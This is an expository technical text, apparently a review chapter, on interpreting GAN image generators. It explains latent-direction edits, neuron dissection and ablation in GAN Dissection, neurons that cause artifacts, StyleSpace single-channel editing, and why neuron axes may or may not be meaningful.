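An accurate boundary shows that the latent code predicts an attribute. An edit is stronger evidence, because the researcher changes only the code and sees the image change. If adding the same vector turns the head in many different faces, that direction controls head pose, at least for the codes and distances tested. The latent space is therefore partly organised by attributes that people recognise, although nobody labelled those attributes during training.

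Härkönen and colleagues found that the codes in StyleGAN2's W space form a single continuous cloud, with no separate clusters for faces with and without glasses. A boundary like InterFaceGAN's has no gap to follow in such a cloud, so it cuts through the cloud itself.

An attribute may also have more than one working direction. Härkönen and colleagues could often produce similar effects with several components, and Yüksel and colleagues found three different ways to make a face smile. The vector n is useful for controlling the attribute, but the generator may have no single internal quantity that corresponds to it.

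Editing the code also does not show which layers or neurons carry out the change. The edited image, G(z + αn), depends only on which image G produces for each code. Two generators could produce the same image for every code through different internal computations, and editing the code could not distinguish them.

Restricting an edit to certain layers helps a little in locating the parts of a GAN that control an attribute. In GANSpace, changing the styles of StyleGAN2's first three layers is enough to turn the head. But these layers contain hundreds of channels, and all the later layers use the altered feature maps to draw the turned face. To find out which channels matter, researchers have to change the activations directly.

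## Finding neurons that draw objects in GANs

In a generator like PGGAN, where the latent code enters only at the first layer, the activations at any later layer must contain the information for everything visible in the image. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore assumed that the middle layers of a church generator contain information about trees. They asked whether this information is spread across a whole layer or carried by a small group of neurons. If a small group carries it, switching off those neurons should remove the trees and leave the church intact.

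The method has two steps. The first finds candidate neurons by comparing each neuron's feature map with the places where objects appear in the generated images. The second tests sets of candidates by ablation and insertion. Most of the experiments used PGGANs trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, such as bedrooms, kitchens and church exteriors.

### Matching feature maps to objects

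Bau and colleagues located objects in the generated images with a segmentation network, which assigns pixels to categories. The network was trained on hand-labelled photographs and could recognise 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The researchers also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves to find neurons that specialise in parts.

In layer 4 of a PGGAN that makes 256 × 256 images, a feature map has only 8 × 8 positions. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarged each map to the size of the image and marked the pixels where its value exceeded a threshold. They then compared this mask, Mᵤ for neuron u, with the mask S_c of the pixels that the segmentation network assigned to concept c. Their measure was intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

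IoU(u, c) = E|Mᵤ ∧ S_c| / E|Mᵤ ∨ S_c|,

where E is an average over random codes.

For example, in a 4 × 4 grid, a neuron might be active in 5 cells and a tree might cover 6, with 4 cells belonging to both. The union has 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 cells, so the IoU is 4/7, or about 0.57. Simple accuracy would be a poor substitute. The two masks agree on 13 of the 16 cells (81%), but a neuron that is never active would still agree with the tree mask on 10 of them (63%), even though its IoU would be 0.

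The formula averages the numerator and denominator separately before dividing, so images with large objects count for more. If a second image has 1 shared cell and a union of 9, the combined IoU is (4 + 1)/(7 + 9), or 0.31, while the mean of the two separate ratios is 0.34.

The threshold affects the result, so Bau and colleagues chose one for each neuron-concept pair, using a separate set of images. They took the value that maximises I/H, where I is the mutual information between whether the neuron is active at a pixel and whether the object is at that pixel, and H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

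Each neuron then received the label of its best-matching concept. In a dining-room generator, one neuron in layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. If the neuron's region and the table's region are equally large, that means they share about half their area. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the neuron didn't simply match one pattern of pixels. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 neurons matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 neurons in layer 4 matched sofas.

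When comparing whole models, Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as matching a concept if its IoU was above 0.05 and its mask was right for more than 75% of pixels. The IoU requirement is lenient, since two regions of equal size meet it if they share a tenth of their area.

In the first of the living-room generator's 14 internal layers, almost no neuron matched an object, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Neurons for objects and their parts were common in layers 4 to 7. From layer 10 onwards, neurons mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The objects also suited the scene. The kitchen generator had neurons for stoves and cabinets, and the conference-room generator had separate neurons for people's heads and bodies.

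Giving the discriminator information during training about the variety within each batch of images also raised the number of matched object, part and material types by more than 40%. Additionally normalising the activations at each position raised the number of neurons matching a concept by 19%.

### Checking the labels against people

For each of the 512 neurons in layer 4 of the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues showed paid online workers the images that activated the neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked for a one- or two-word description. Each neuron received 5 to 9 descriptions. For 201 neurons, at least half the workers used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

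The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of these 201 neurons. It chose the same word as the workers for 104, and most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" instead of "sofa". A second group of raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels (96%, according to the paper). In the five failures, the workers saw only 20 images, while the algorithm used over 1,000. One neuron looked like a sofa neuron in its top images but responded mostly to ceilings in the larger sample.

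The 96% therefore applies only to neurons that people could already describe. The other 311 neurons, 61% of the layer, had no consistent human label, and the check did not measure the accuracy of any automatic labels they received.

The remaining 47 of the 201 neurons had a clear human description but no confident automatic label. Some of them responded to things missing from the segmentation network's list of categories. One was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, which were common in the training photographs. Automatic labeling can't identify a concept that isn't on the list, and it may give the neuron the nearest available label instead.

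Distorted images also cause errors, because the segmentation network was trained on real photographs. When Bau and colleagues analysed an older, weaker GAN trained on bedrooms, some neurons received labels such as "sky" and "ground". They removed many of these labels by excluding neurons that were most active in unrealistic images.

### Choosing which neurons to switch

A good match is still only a correlation. A neuron could be active wherever there are trees because it draws the shadows beneath them. Bau and colleagues therefore generated each image twice, once with a set of neurons U ablated (x_off) and once with the same set inserted (x_on). For insertion, they set the neurons to a vector k, the average activations at places where the generator draws the object. The average causal effect of U on concept c is

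δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where s_c is the share of the tested area that the segmentation network assigns to c. The average runs over codes and positions. They also divided by the concept's usual share, so that they could compare rare objects with common ones.

Suppose doors normally cover 2% of the tested area, but 10% with the neurons on and 1% with them off. The difference is 9 percentage points, or 4.5 after dividing by the usual 2%. Of those 9 points, 8 come from insertion and 1 from ablation. A set of neurons can therefore score well mainly because it adds doors, even if the generator draws most of its ordinary doors in some other way.

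Bau and colleagues found that objects usually depend on more than one neuron, so they had to search for sets. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 neurons from 512, far too many to try. Instead, they gave every neuron a weight aᵤ between 0 and 1 and intervened partially:

- partial ablation changes the activation rᵤ to (1 − aᵤ)rᵤ
- partial insertion changes it to aᵤkᵤ + (1 − aᵤ)rᵤ.

With an activation of 8, an insertion value of 20 and a weight of 0.25, the neuron goes to 6 in the first case and 11 in the second. Because the image now changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust all of them together to minimise

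−δ(a → c) + λ‖a‖₂.

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises large weights to discourage using more neurons than necessary. Each neuron's weight started at its IoU score, scaled so that the best-matching neuron started at 1.

Most places in a church scene could never hold a door, so Bau and colleagues chose the training positions for rare objects selectively. Half came from places where the generator had drawn the object, and half from places without the object where it would appear if all the neurons were set to k. At the end, they kept the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero. They used the same 20 neurons for every image.

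### Removing furniture and adding doors

In the conference-room generator, switching off 20 of 512 neurons removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and for windows. Tables and chairs were harder to remove; they became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

In bedrooms, however, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms, and in some scenes a painting or something similar replaced them. Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is easy to remove when the generator has learned to treat it as optional. A conference room needs chairs, and nearly every bedroom in the training photographs has a window.

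A simpler explanation may be that some objects depend on more neurons than others. Each ablation removed 20 neurons, which would affect an object that depends on 100 less than one that depends on 25. In an experiment on trees in the church generator, ablating larger sets of neurons did remove more of the trees. An object that remains may also have backup neurons, and ablation sets neurons to zero, which may be an unusual value for some of them. Either would make the size of an ablation effect harder to interpret.

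In the best-known experiment, Bau and colleagues added doors to churches. They set 20 door neurons in layer 4 to the values these neurons usually have for doors, but only at one position, which corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel block of the final image. On buildings, this often produced a door whose size, angle and material suited the wall. It worked best where there was already a window or bricks. An existing door sometimes got bigger. The intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

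Later layers therefore use both the neurons' values and the surroundings to determine whether a door appears and what it looks like, so the neurons don't contain a finished picture of a door. Bau and colleagues traced the inserted signal through the network and found that the changes it caused grew from layer to layer, peaking at layer 12. By layer 14, the changes were larger near buildings than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, still listed as an open question how later layers suppress the signal.

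Part of the explanation may be that the other 492 neurons at the chosen position kept their values for sky, as did all the neurons at neighbouring positions. The next layer therefore received a weak signal for a door mixed with a strong signal for sky.

### The 2020 follow-up

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a simpler version of the method to PGGANs that generate kitchens and churches, and to an image classifier. They counted a neuron as active wherever its value was in the top 1% of its own values, and used this threshold for every concept. They chose which neurons to intervene on by IoU alone, without searching for those with the largest causal effect.

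Layer 5 of the kitchen generator had 19 neurons for objects, 41 for parts of objects, 6 for colours and 1 for a material, this time with a minimum IoU of 0.04. Some concepts, such as "oven" and "chair", each matched several neurons. In the classifier, by contrast, neurons for whole objects were most common in the last convolutional layer. This difference makes sense because the generator's final output is pixels, which are the classifier's input.

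The segmentation network's published accuracy was only 23.4% mean IoU on objects, so some of the measured mismatch between a neuron and an object comes from the network's own errors.

In the kitchen generator, the activation of a single neuron, number 314, helps predict whether an image has a large window. Bau and colleagues compared 800 generated kitchens with large windows and 800 without. A cut-off on the neuron's highest activation separated the two groups with 78.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the generator also drew large windows in some images where neuron 314 wasn't active, so other neurons can probably produce windows too.

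In the church generator, switching off the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been. Bau and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the generator computes more of the scene than appears in the final image, including parts of buildings hidden behind trees.

There is another possible explanation. They switched the neurons off in layer 4, and about ten more layers processed the activations before the image was finished. Those layers might fill any gap in a building with plausible walls and windows, even if no earlier layer had represented what was behind the tree. Finding the hidden windows in the activations of the unaltered image would be better evidence.

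The follow-up repeated the door experiment at every position in 10,000 images. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. This shows that the original examples weren't just a lucky selection. The result also doesn't depend on the details of the 2018 search, because the researchers chose the door neurons differently and forced them to a different value.

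### Neurons that cause visible flaws

GANs sometimes produce artifacts, such as smeared textures or patches that don't resemble anything. In the original study, Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that cause them. For each neuron, they viewed the ten images from a sample of 1,000 that activated it most, and noted the neurons whose images had obvious flaws. They found 20 such neurons among 512 in about ten minutes.

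They measured the effect of removing them with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. As Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain, an image-recognition network called Inception-v3 converts every image into a vector of features. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the real (r) and generated (g) vectors:

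FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², which is zero when the means and standard deviations both match.

| Images | FID | Judged more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact neurons off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
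| 20 random neurons off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The control shows that removing 20 random neurons doesn't improve the pictures. But the test used 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activated the artifact neurons. These images were likely to be flawed, so the gain on ordinary output would presumably be smaller. *On the Units of GANs* reaches the same conclusion from what seems to be the same experiment, but gives different numbers (52.87 before, 32.11 after and a preference of 79.0%).

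Bau and colleagues also tried to find artifact neurons automatically. For each neuron, they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most and calculated the FID of those images. Of the 20 neurons with the worst scores, 10 were also on the manual list.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested this automatic method on three PGGANs and proposed another. They labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed and trained a classifier on them. A heat map of the regions that most influenced the classifier then served as a rough mask of each flaw, and they scored neurons by their average IoU with these masks. In effect, they treated "flaw" as one more object. The table shows FID for 1,000 flawed images from each model:

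| Intervention | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random neurons | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Neurons with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Neurons that overlap with flaws | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Overlapping neurons, weakened in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| For comparison: 1,000 normal images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Ablating the neurons picked by the original automatic method improved images of churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, even compared with ablating random neurons. One of the neurons it picked for churches had the fifth-worst FID of the 512 neurons, yet produced images that looked perfectly natural. A neuron can score badly because it is active in unusual images, whether or not they are flawed.

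The most successful method in the table weakened a fifth of the neurons in each of several early layers without setting them to zero. When people looked at the images again after the repair, they classed about half of them as normal (53% for faces, 54.5% for churches and 46.8% for bedrooms). The repair also removed some people's glasses, turned one face to a different angle, and changed the structure of one church.

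Tousi and colleagues also found that some flaws depend on particular groups of neurons. Removing the top 20 neurons didn't repair a texture error in an image of a church, but removing 15 they picked by hand for that error did. Removing more neurons shrank the flaw but also degraded the trees and the building.

### Repeating the ablations on StyleGAN

StyleGAN is harder to analyse this way because of its style parameters. In StyleGAN2, these parameters effectively change the convolution weights for every image, so a neuron's role may vary more between images. Several groups still adapted the ablation method, mostly to study artifacts.

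The original StyleGAN put a small, blurred circle in almost every face image. In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) switched off the neuron in an 8 × 8 layer that was most active at the circle, and the circle moved. They then switched off the neuron most active at the new location, and it moved again. They ran this test on a version trained without StyleGAN's random noise to make sure the noise hadn't caused the movement. In a later layer with 128 × 128 positions, switching off one neuron changed the circle's colour or texture but not its location, and the circle stayed in place even when they switched off all but one neuron.

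Tan and colleagues traced the circles to a normalisation step, which subtracts each feature map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a share p of the positions has a large value and the rest are close to zero, the large values become about

√((1 − p)/p)

after this step. For one position in an 8 × 8 map, p is 1/64 and the result is about 7.9. For a face covering a quarter of the map, it is only about 1.7. Small peaks therefore grow at the expense of large objects, and when one neuron's peak disappears, the next-strongest can take over. An ablation that moves the artifact shows that the neuron helped to determine its position, but the cause was a process that affected many neurons. StyleGAN2 replaced the normalisation step, and the circles disappeared.

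On StyleGAN2, Tousi and colleagues had to score the neurons separately for each image. FID improved only slightly, from 117.91 to 113.08, on a small sample of 100 flawed faces.

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, used no labelled flaws. They looked for neurons that are active only in a small region of latent space around the current code, on the theory that the generator has learned such regions poorly. They weakened 100 neurons at a time and measured the results with a realism score, which compares each image with similar real ones. The score rose in all four StyleGAN2 models (cars, cats, horses and faces), though for horses only from 1.053 to 1.054. It also rose slightly for PGGAN faces but fell for PGGAN bedrooms and churches. Tousi and colleagues had repaired many flawed images from those two kinds of model, so the problem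 may be the choice of neurons rather than ablation itself.

The largest improvement on StyleGAN2 came from Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*. They used "neuron" for one channel at one position, so an 8 × 8 layer with 512 channels has 32,768 neurons in their sense. From 30,000 random codes, they estimated how often each one is active. When generating an image, they then set to zero any active neuron that is normally active at most 30% of the time. They tested this on 1,300 faces that they had labelled as flawed, and compared it with switching off a random 30% of the active neurons:

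| Layers changed | FID, rarely active neurons off | FID, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| 0 | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| 1 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 55.4 |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 29.6 | 178.0 |

Random ablation in layer 0 or layer 1 also lowered FID, and in layer 0 it lowered it slightly more than targeted ablation did. A lower FID after a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated neurons were responsible. The results for layer 3 and for all three layers together are much more convincing, though the random sets may have contained more neurons than the targeted ones.

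The rarely active neurons seem to draw unusual things as well as artifacts, so "artifact neurons" would be too narrow a name for them. Out of 50,000 faces, Choi and colleagues compared the 2,000 in which the most of these neurons were active with the 2,000 in which the fewest were. The first group scored lower on fidelity (0.76 compared with 0.91) but higher on diversity (0.48 compared with 0.22). When they extended the ablation to later layers, most of the background vanished and hairstyles changed.

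### When the object is spread over many neurons

*GAN Dissection* looks for concepts in individual neurons before combining the neurons into sets. In *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu and Zheng (2021) instead used all the neurons together. They enlarged the feature maps from every layer except the last to the size of the image, so that each pixel had a value from every channel in those layers. They then learned one vector of weights for each category, such as hair or nose, and assigned each pixel to the category with the highest weighted sum of its values.

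This simple rule agreed well with a segmentation network. On StyleGAN2 faces, its mean IoU was 79.7%, compared with 81.0% for the better of two nonlinear alternatives. On PGGAN churches, the figures were 51.3% and 53.0%. Sixteen labelled faces were enough to reach 70.2%. A weighted sum of the feature maps can thus locate each object, even when no single neuron matches it. But locating hair with a weighted sum doesn't show that the generator uses the same sum to draw it, just as a single neuron's high IoU doesn't show that the generator uses that neuron to draw the object.

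*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts such weighted sums as units, as well as single neurons. IoU can be calculated for any direction, so comparing the neurons' axes with randomly rotated ones would test whether the neurons' axes match objects better than other directions do.

In *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, Herdt and Maass (2024) changed whole activation vectors, meaning the values of all channels at one position. They copied the vector from a place where the generator had drawn something, such as fur, and pasted it into other positions. In a StyleGAN2 model of wild animals, fur spread evenly over the painted area, but filling the whole layer with one eye vector gave a single long, stretched eye with fur below it. Pasting the eye vector in small, separate blocks gave a grid of normal eyes, so an eye depends on contrast with what surrounds it.

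Herdt and Maass say their method can paint a structure into any context, whereas Bau and colleagues could add doors only in some contexts. That would fit the idea that doors fail in the sky because most of the neurons there still have their values for sky. However, their main demonstration painted tissue types into microscope images with a GAN of their own design, and didn't include anything as out of place as a door in the sky. They also warn that in StyleGAN2 the result depends on the style parameters that enter after the painted layer.

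In *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) divide a layer's activations for one image into components instead of looking for meaningful neurons. The components add up to the full activations, and each is responsible for a particular group of image patches. Each component must also add the same pattern to the image regardless of the other components. The door neurons don't meet this requirement, because their effect depends on whether they act on a wall or on the sky.

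Chen and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the components' values mattered much in StyleGAN2, BigGAN and two other generators, including a one-step diffusion model. The calculation covers every combination of patches, so they had to limit it to 9 of the 36 patches in each image. The components correspond to groups of patches and have no names such as "door" or "tree", so a person would still have to work out what each one draws.

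## When single channels work as editing controls

In the *GAN Dissection* experiments, researchers switched off 20 neurons at a time to remove the trees from a church scene. In StyleGAN2, changing one channel's style parameter is often enough to open a mouth or turn hair grey. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found many such parameters in StyleSpace, or S, the space of the generator's per-channel style parameters.

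Each convolution in StyleGAN2 mixes the feature maps of one layer into those of the next. Before mixing them, the generator multiplies every incoming feature map i by its own style parameter sᵢ. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, got the same effect by scaling the convolution's weights K:

K′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · Kᵢⱼₖ,

where j numbers the outgoing feature maps and k the positions in the convolution's small window. A further step, called demodulation, divides the weights that lead to each outgoing map by √(Σᵢₖ K′ᵢⱼₖ²), which keeps large style values from inflating the signal.

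Adding α to one style parameter sᵤ is both an edit along a latent direction, the axis eᵤ of S, and a change to a single neuron, because it turns one channel up or down. It differs from the insertions in *GAN Dissection*, which force a value even where the channel was at zero. A style parameter multiplies the existing feature map, so it can't create a signal where the map is zero.

A StyleGAN2 model for 1,024 × 1,024 images has 9,088 style parameters. Of these, 6,048 scale feature maps, and the other 3,040 belong to tRGB layers, which are small layers that convert feature maps into colours. For comparison, W has 512 dimensions, and W+ has 18 × 512 = 9,216.

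### Scoring the axes of a latent space

To find out which space has the most meaningful axes, Wu and colleagues used three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. All three come from regressors trained to predict attributes, such as smiling or grey hair, from the latent vector. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of dimension i for predicting attribute j.

- **Disentanglement** is high if each dimension matters for only one attribute. For dimension i, divide the importances by their sum to get shares, compute the entropy of these shares (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and subtract it from 1. The overall score is an average in which important dimensions count for more.
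- **Completeness** is high if each attribute depends on only one dimension. The calculation is the same, but with the shares taken across dimensions for each attribute.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy of the predictions.

With two attributes, a dimension whose importance splits 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.47 and a disentanglement score of 0.53. An even split has a disentanglement score of 0. Even a small share of importance on a second attribute lowers the score sharply, so a value such as 0.75 is fairly high.

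Wu and colleagues drew 500,000 random codes for a face model and scored the images with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal, and for each one used only the 2% of images with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest. They ran a separate comparison for W+, with these results:

| Image set | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
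|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| First | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| First | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Second | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The two sets of scores can't be compared. For the second, Wu and colleagues gave each of the 18 layers a different random w, which produced less natural faces and left only 25 usable attributes. The disentanglement score for S fell from 0.75 to 0.63, so the scores depend partly on the images and classifiers as well as on the space.

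The style parameters are an affine function of w, so for a normally generated image, S can't contain any information that W lacks. S's higher disentanglement and completeness must come from how the same information is arranged along the axes.

However, S has almost 18 times as many axes as W, which gives each attribute more chances to match one of them. *DCI-ES* (2022) recommends reporting a representation's size, and how complex a predictor has to be to use it, alongside the three scores. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since W+ has slightly more dimensions than S but scored lower.

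Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, repeated the measurement on StyleGAN3. With aligned face photographs as training data, S scored 0.89 for disentanglement and 0.76 for completeness, compared with 0.47 and 0.43 for W. With unaligned photographs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.85 for S and 0.45 and 0.41 for W. They did not score W+, because the attribute classifiers were unreliable on the unnatural images that random mixtures of codes produce. The same doubt applies to the W+ comparison on StyleGAN2. *LatentSwap3D* (2022), which studies GANs that generate three-dimensional scenes, also reports better scores for S where S was tested.

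### Locating channels with gradient maps

Even when the average score is high, a user still has to find which of the 6,048 channels to change. Wu and colleagues located channels by computing how strongly each part of the image responds to a tiny change in one style parameter. They used the resulting gradient map Gᵤ, on a 32 × 32 grid, in place of the feature map from *GAN Dissection*. The gradient map shows where changing the parameter would alter the image, whereas a feature map shows where a neuron is active.

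A segmentation network marks the region M_c that belongs to a category c, such as hair. Wu and colleagues thresholded the gradient map so that it covered the same area as M_c, and then calculated

OC = |(Gᵤ > t) ∩ M_c| / |M_c|².

The square in the denominator favours small regions. If 8 cells overlap in a region of 10, the coefficient is 8/100 = 0.08. If 160 cells overlap in a region of 200, also 80%, it is 160/40,000 = 0.004. Without a correction like this, large regions such as hair and background would have the highest coefficient too often.

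They repeated this for 1,000 images and counted a channel as locally active if the same category came first in most of them, and at least twice as often as the runner-up. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (31%) qualified, compared with 15% in a model of cars and 8% in a model of bedrooms. More than half of the locally active face channels affected clothes or hair. The 3,040 tRGB parameters changed colours across larger areas, and none had a local effect.

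These counts depend on the cut-off. In *StyleAlign*, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) required the same region to come first in 75% of images and found only 260 local channels across eight regions of their face model. Clothes accounted for 34 of them, compared with roughly 650 in the earlier study.

A local effect is also not necessarily meaningful. The StyleSpace researchers inspected the most localised channels in nine regions of the face model and used their own judgment to decide which ones made sense. They accepted 62 of the top 90 (the first ten in each region), including all ten for eyebrows but only four for ears. Of the top 180, they accepted 103. Some of the accepted channels were very specific, with separate ones controlling whether an ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

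### Finding a channel from a few examples

The second method starts with an attribute. A user collects images that have it, and the method looks for channels whose values are unusual in those images. For each channel, it converts the style value of every example to a normalised difference,

δ = (s − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over all generated images. The channel's relevance is the size of the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

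θ = |mean of δ| / (standard deviation of δ).

Suppose three grey-haired faces have differences of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 on one channel. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 0.16, and θ is about 12. On another channel the differences are 5, −1 and 2. The mean is again 2, but θ is only 0.8 because the differences vary much more from face to face.

Wu and colleagues first ranked channels for each of 26 attributes, using 1,000 examples per attribute, and checked the top 30 by hand. For 16 attributes, including smiling, glasses, lipstick and grey hair, at least one channel controlled the attribute without obvious side effects. For 14 of those, the top-ranked channel did so. Eight channels controlled bangs, each producing a different hairstyle, and three of them also controlled a receding hairline. A single channel controlled both black and blond hair. Channels therefore don't always match English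 words one to one.

The other ten attributes had no clean single channel. "Young" was one of them, although wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which are all associated with age, each had their own channel. The method also missed the channels for arched and bushy eyebrows, which the gradient maps had already located.

Finding a suitable channel can take far fewer examples than finding a direction with InterFaceGAN, which needs about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples. For sideburns, smiling and grey hair, Wu and colleagues drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30 examples and checked whether the five top-ranked channels included one they had already verified. With 20 examples, and with the search limited to channels active in the relevant part of the face, this succeeded more than 92% of the time. But all three attributes were already known to have a suitable channel, and a user who wants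 to edit a new attribute doesn't know whether one exists.

Later work on StyleGAN2 has similar findings. *Generative Fields* (2025) found that edits to pose and expression depend mainly on a few of the model's 4,928 style parameters. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) describes single channels, all identified by visual inspection, that open the mouth or change gaze direction in a StyleGAN trained on macaque faces.

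### Measuring side effects

Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency (AD) to compare the side effects of editing methods. They edited each image until a classifier's raw score for the target attribute, lₜ, had changed by a set amount, so that every method made an equally strong edit. Then they recorded the change Δlᵢ in every other attribute's score and divided it by σ(lᵢ), the standard deviation of that score over generated images. Mean-AD averages the results over the other attributes, and max-AD takes the largest.

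Mean-AD and max-AD are both needed because the mean can hide a change in a single attribute. If an edit shifts the score for glasses by 0.3 standard deviations and doesn't change 29 other attributes, mean-AD is only 0.01, but max-AD is 0.3.

On 3,000 images, single style channels had a lower mean-AD and max-AD than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN for gender, grey hair and lipstick, at every strength tested. They also changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network. GANSpace's edit for grey hair aged the rest of the face, and InterFaceGAN's added wrinkles. The comparison somewhat favours StyleSpace, because it has a clean channel for each of these attributes. It doesn't cover attributes like "young", which can only be edited with a direction through many channels.

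The measure also relies on classifiers that have learned entangled attributes. The lipstick classifier often failed to detect lipstick on men who were clearly wearing it, and the grey-hair classifier often missed grey-haired women. Wu and colleagues therefore used changes in the classifier's score, regardless of whether the score was above or below the cut-off. They also used unedited copies with fresh StyleGAN noise to measure how much the scores vary without an edit. These precautions reduce the problem, but a classifier that associates grey hair with wrinkles could still miss a visible side effect or detect one that isn't there.

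Changing one coordinate of S nearly always gives the generator a style vector that no w could have produced, a drawback that these tests only partly measure. The generator computes all 9,088 style parameters from the 512 numbers in w, so ordinary style vectors lie on a flat surface of at most 512 dimensions, and a change to one coordinate rarely stays on it. Moderate edits still look natural. The problem was more visible when Wu and colleagues edited real photographs, which first required finding a code that reproduced each one. Searching in S gave the most accurate reproductions, but editing those codes caused more artifacts than editing codes found in W. They got good results by training an encoder to propose a style vector and refining it for only 50 steps.

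### Why an axis should mean anything

Single-channel edits work, but it isn't obvious why they should, since a neuron's axis is only one of countless directions in activation space.

Take a layer with two neurons and the activations r = (3, 1). Suppose the later layers use them to compute two attributes:

smile = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and age = (r₁ − r₂)/√2.

For this image, smile is 4/√2 = 2.83 and age is 2/√2 = 1.41. Adding the vector (1, 1) gives (4, 2), which raises smile to 4.24 and leaves age at 1.41, so this direction controls smile alone. Setting r₁ to zero instead gives (0, 1), which lowers smile to 0.71 and age to −0.71. A researcher who tested only single neurons would conclude that the layer mixes the two attributes.

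Now multiply the activations by the matrix

Q = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

and let the next layer multiply by Q again before doing anything else. (Strictly speaking, Q combines a rotation with a mirror reflection, which makes no difference here.) Since QQ is the identity matrix, the second multiplication undoes the first, and every image stays exactly the same. But the layer's activations are now (2.83, 1.41), so the first neuron is smile and the second is age. Setting the first to zero removes the smile and leaves age at 1.41. The layer now looks perfectly disentangled, although the model draws the same pictures as before.

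Directional edits have the same effect on the image after the change of coordinates. For example, adding the old vector (1, 1) now means adding (√2, 0). A claim about a neuron depends on the coordinates, so anyone making it needs a reason to prefer one set of axes to another.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a preferred set a privileged basis. One example they give of a space without a privileged basis is a transformer's residual stream, whose coordinates one can rotate freely. In diffusion transformers, however, a few dominant channels can stand out.

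### Operations that act on one channel at a time

In StyleGAN2, two operations prevent the toy layer's rotation from being undone. The first is the activation function, which acts on each number separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If Q comes first, (3, −1) becomes (1.41, 2.83). ReLU leaves both numbers alone because they are positive, and undoing Q then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The same argument applies to StyleGAN2's leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers without removing them.

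The second is the per-channel scaling. With style parameters of 2 and 1, the activations (3, 1) become (6, 1). If Q is applied first, scaling turns (2.83, 1.41) into (5.66, 1.41), and undoing Q gives (5, 3) rather than (6, 1). No fixed change to the next layer's weights could correct this for every image, because the style parameters differ between images.

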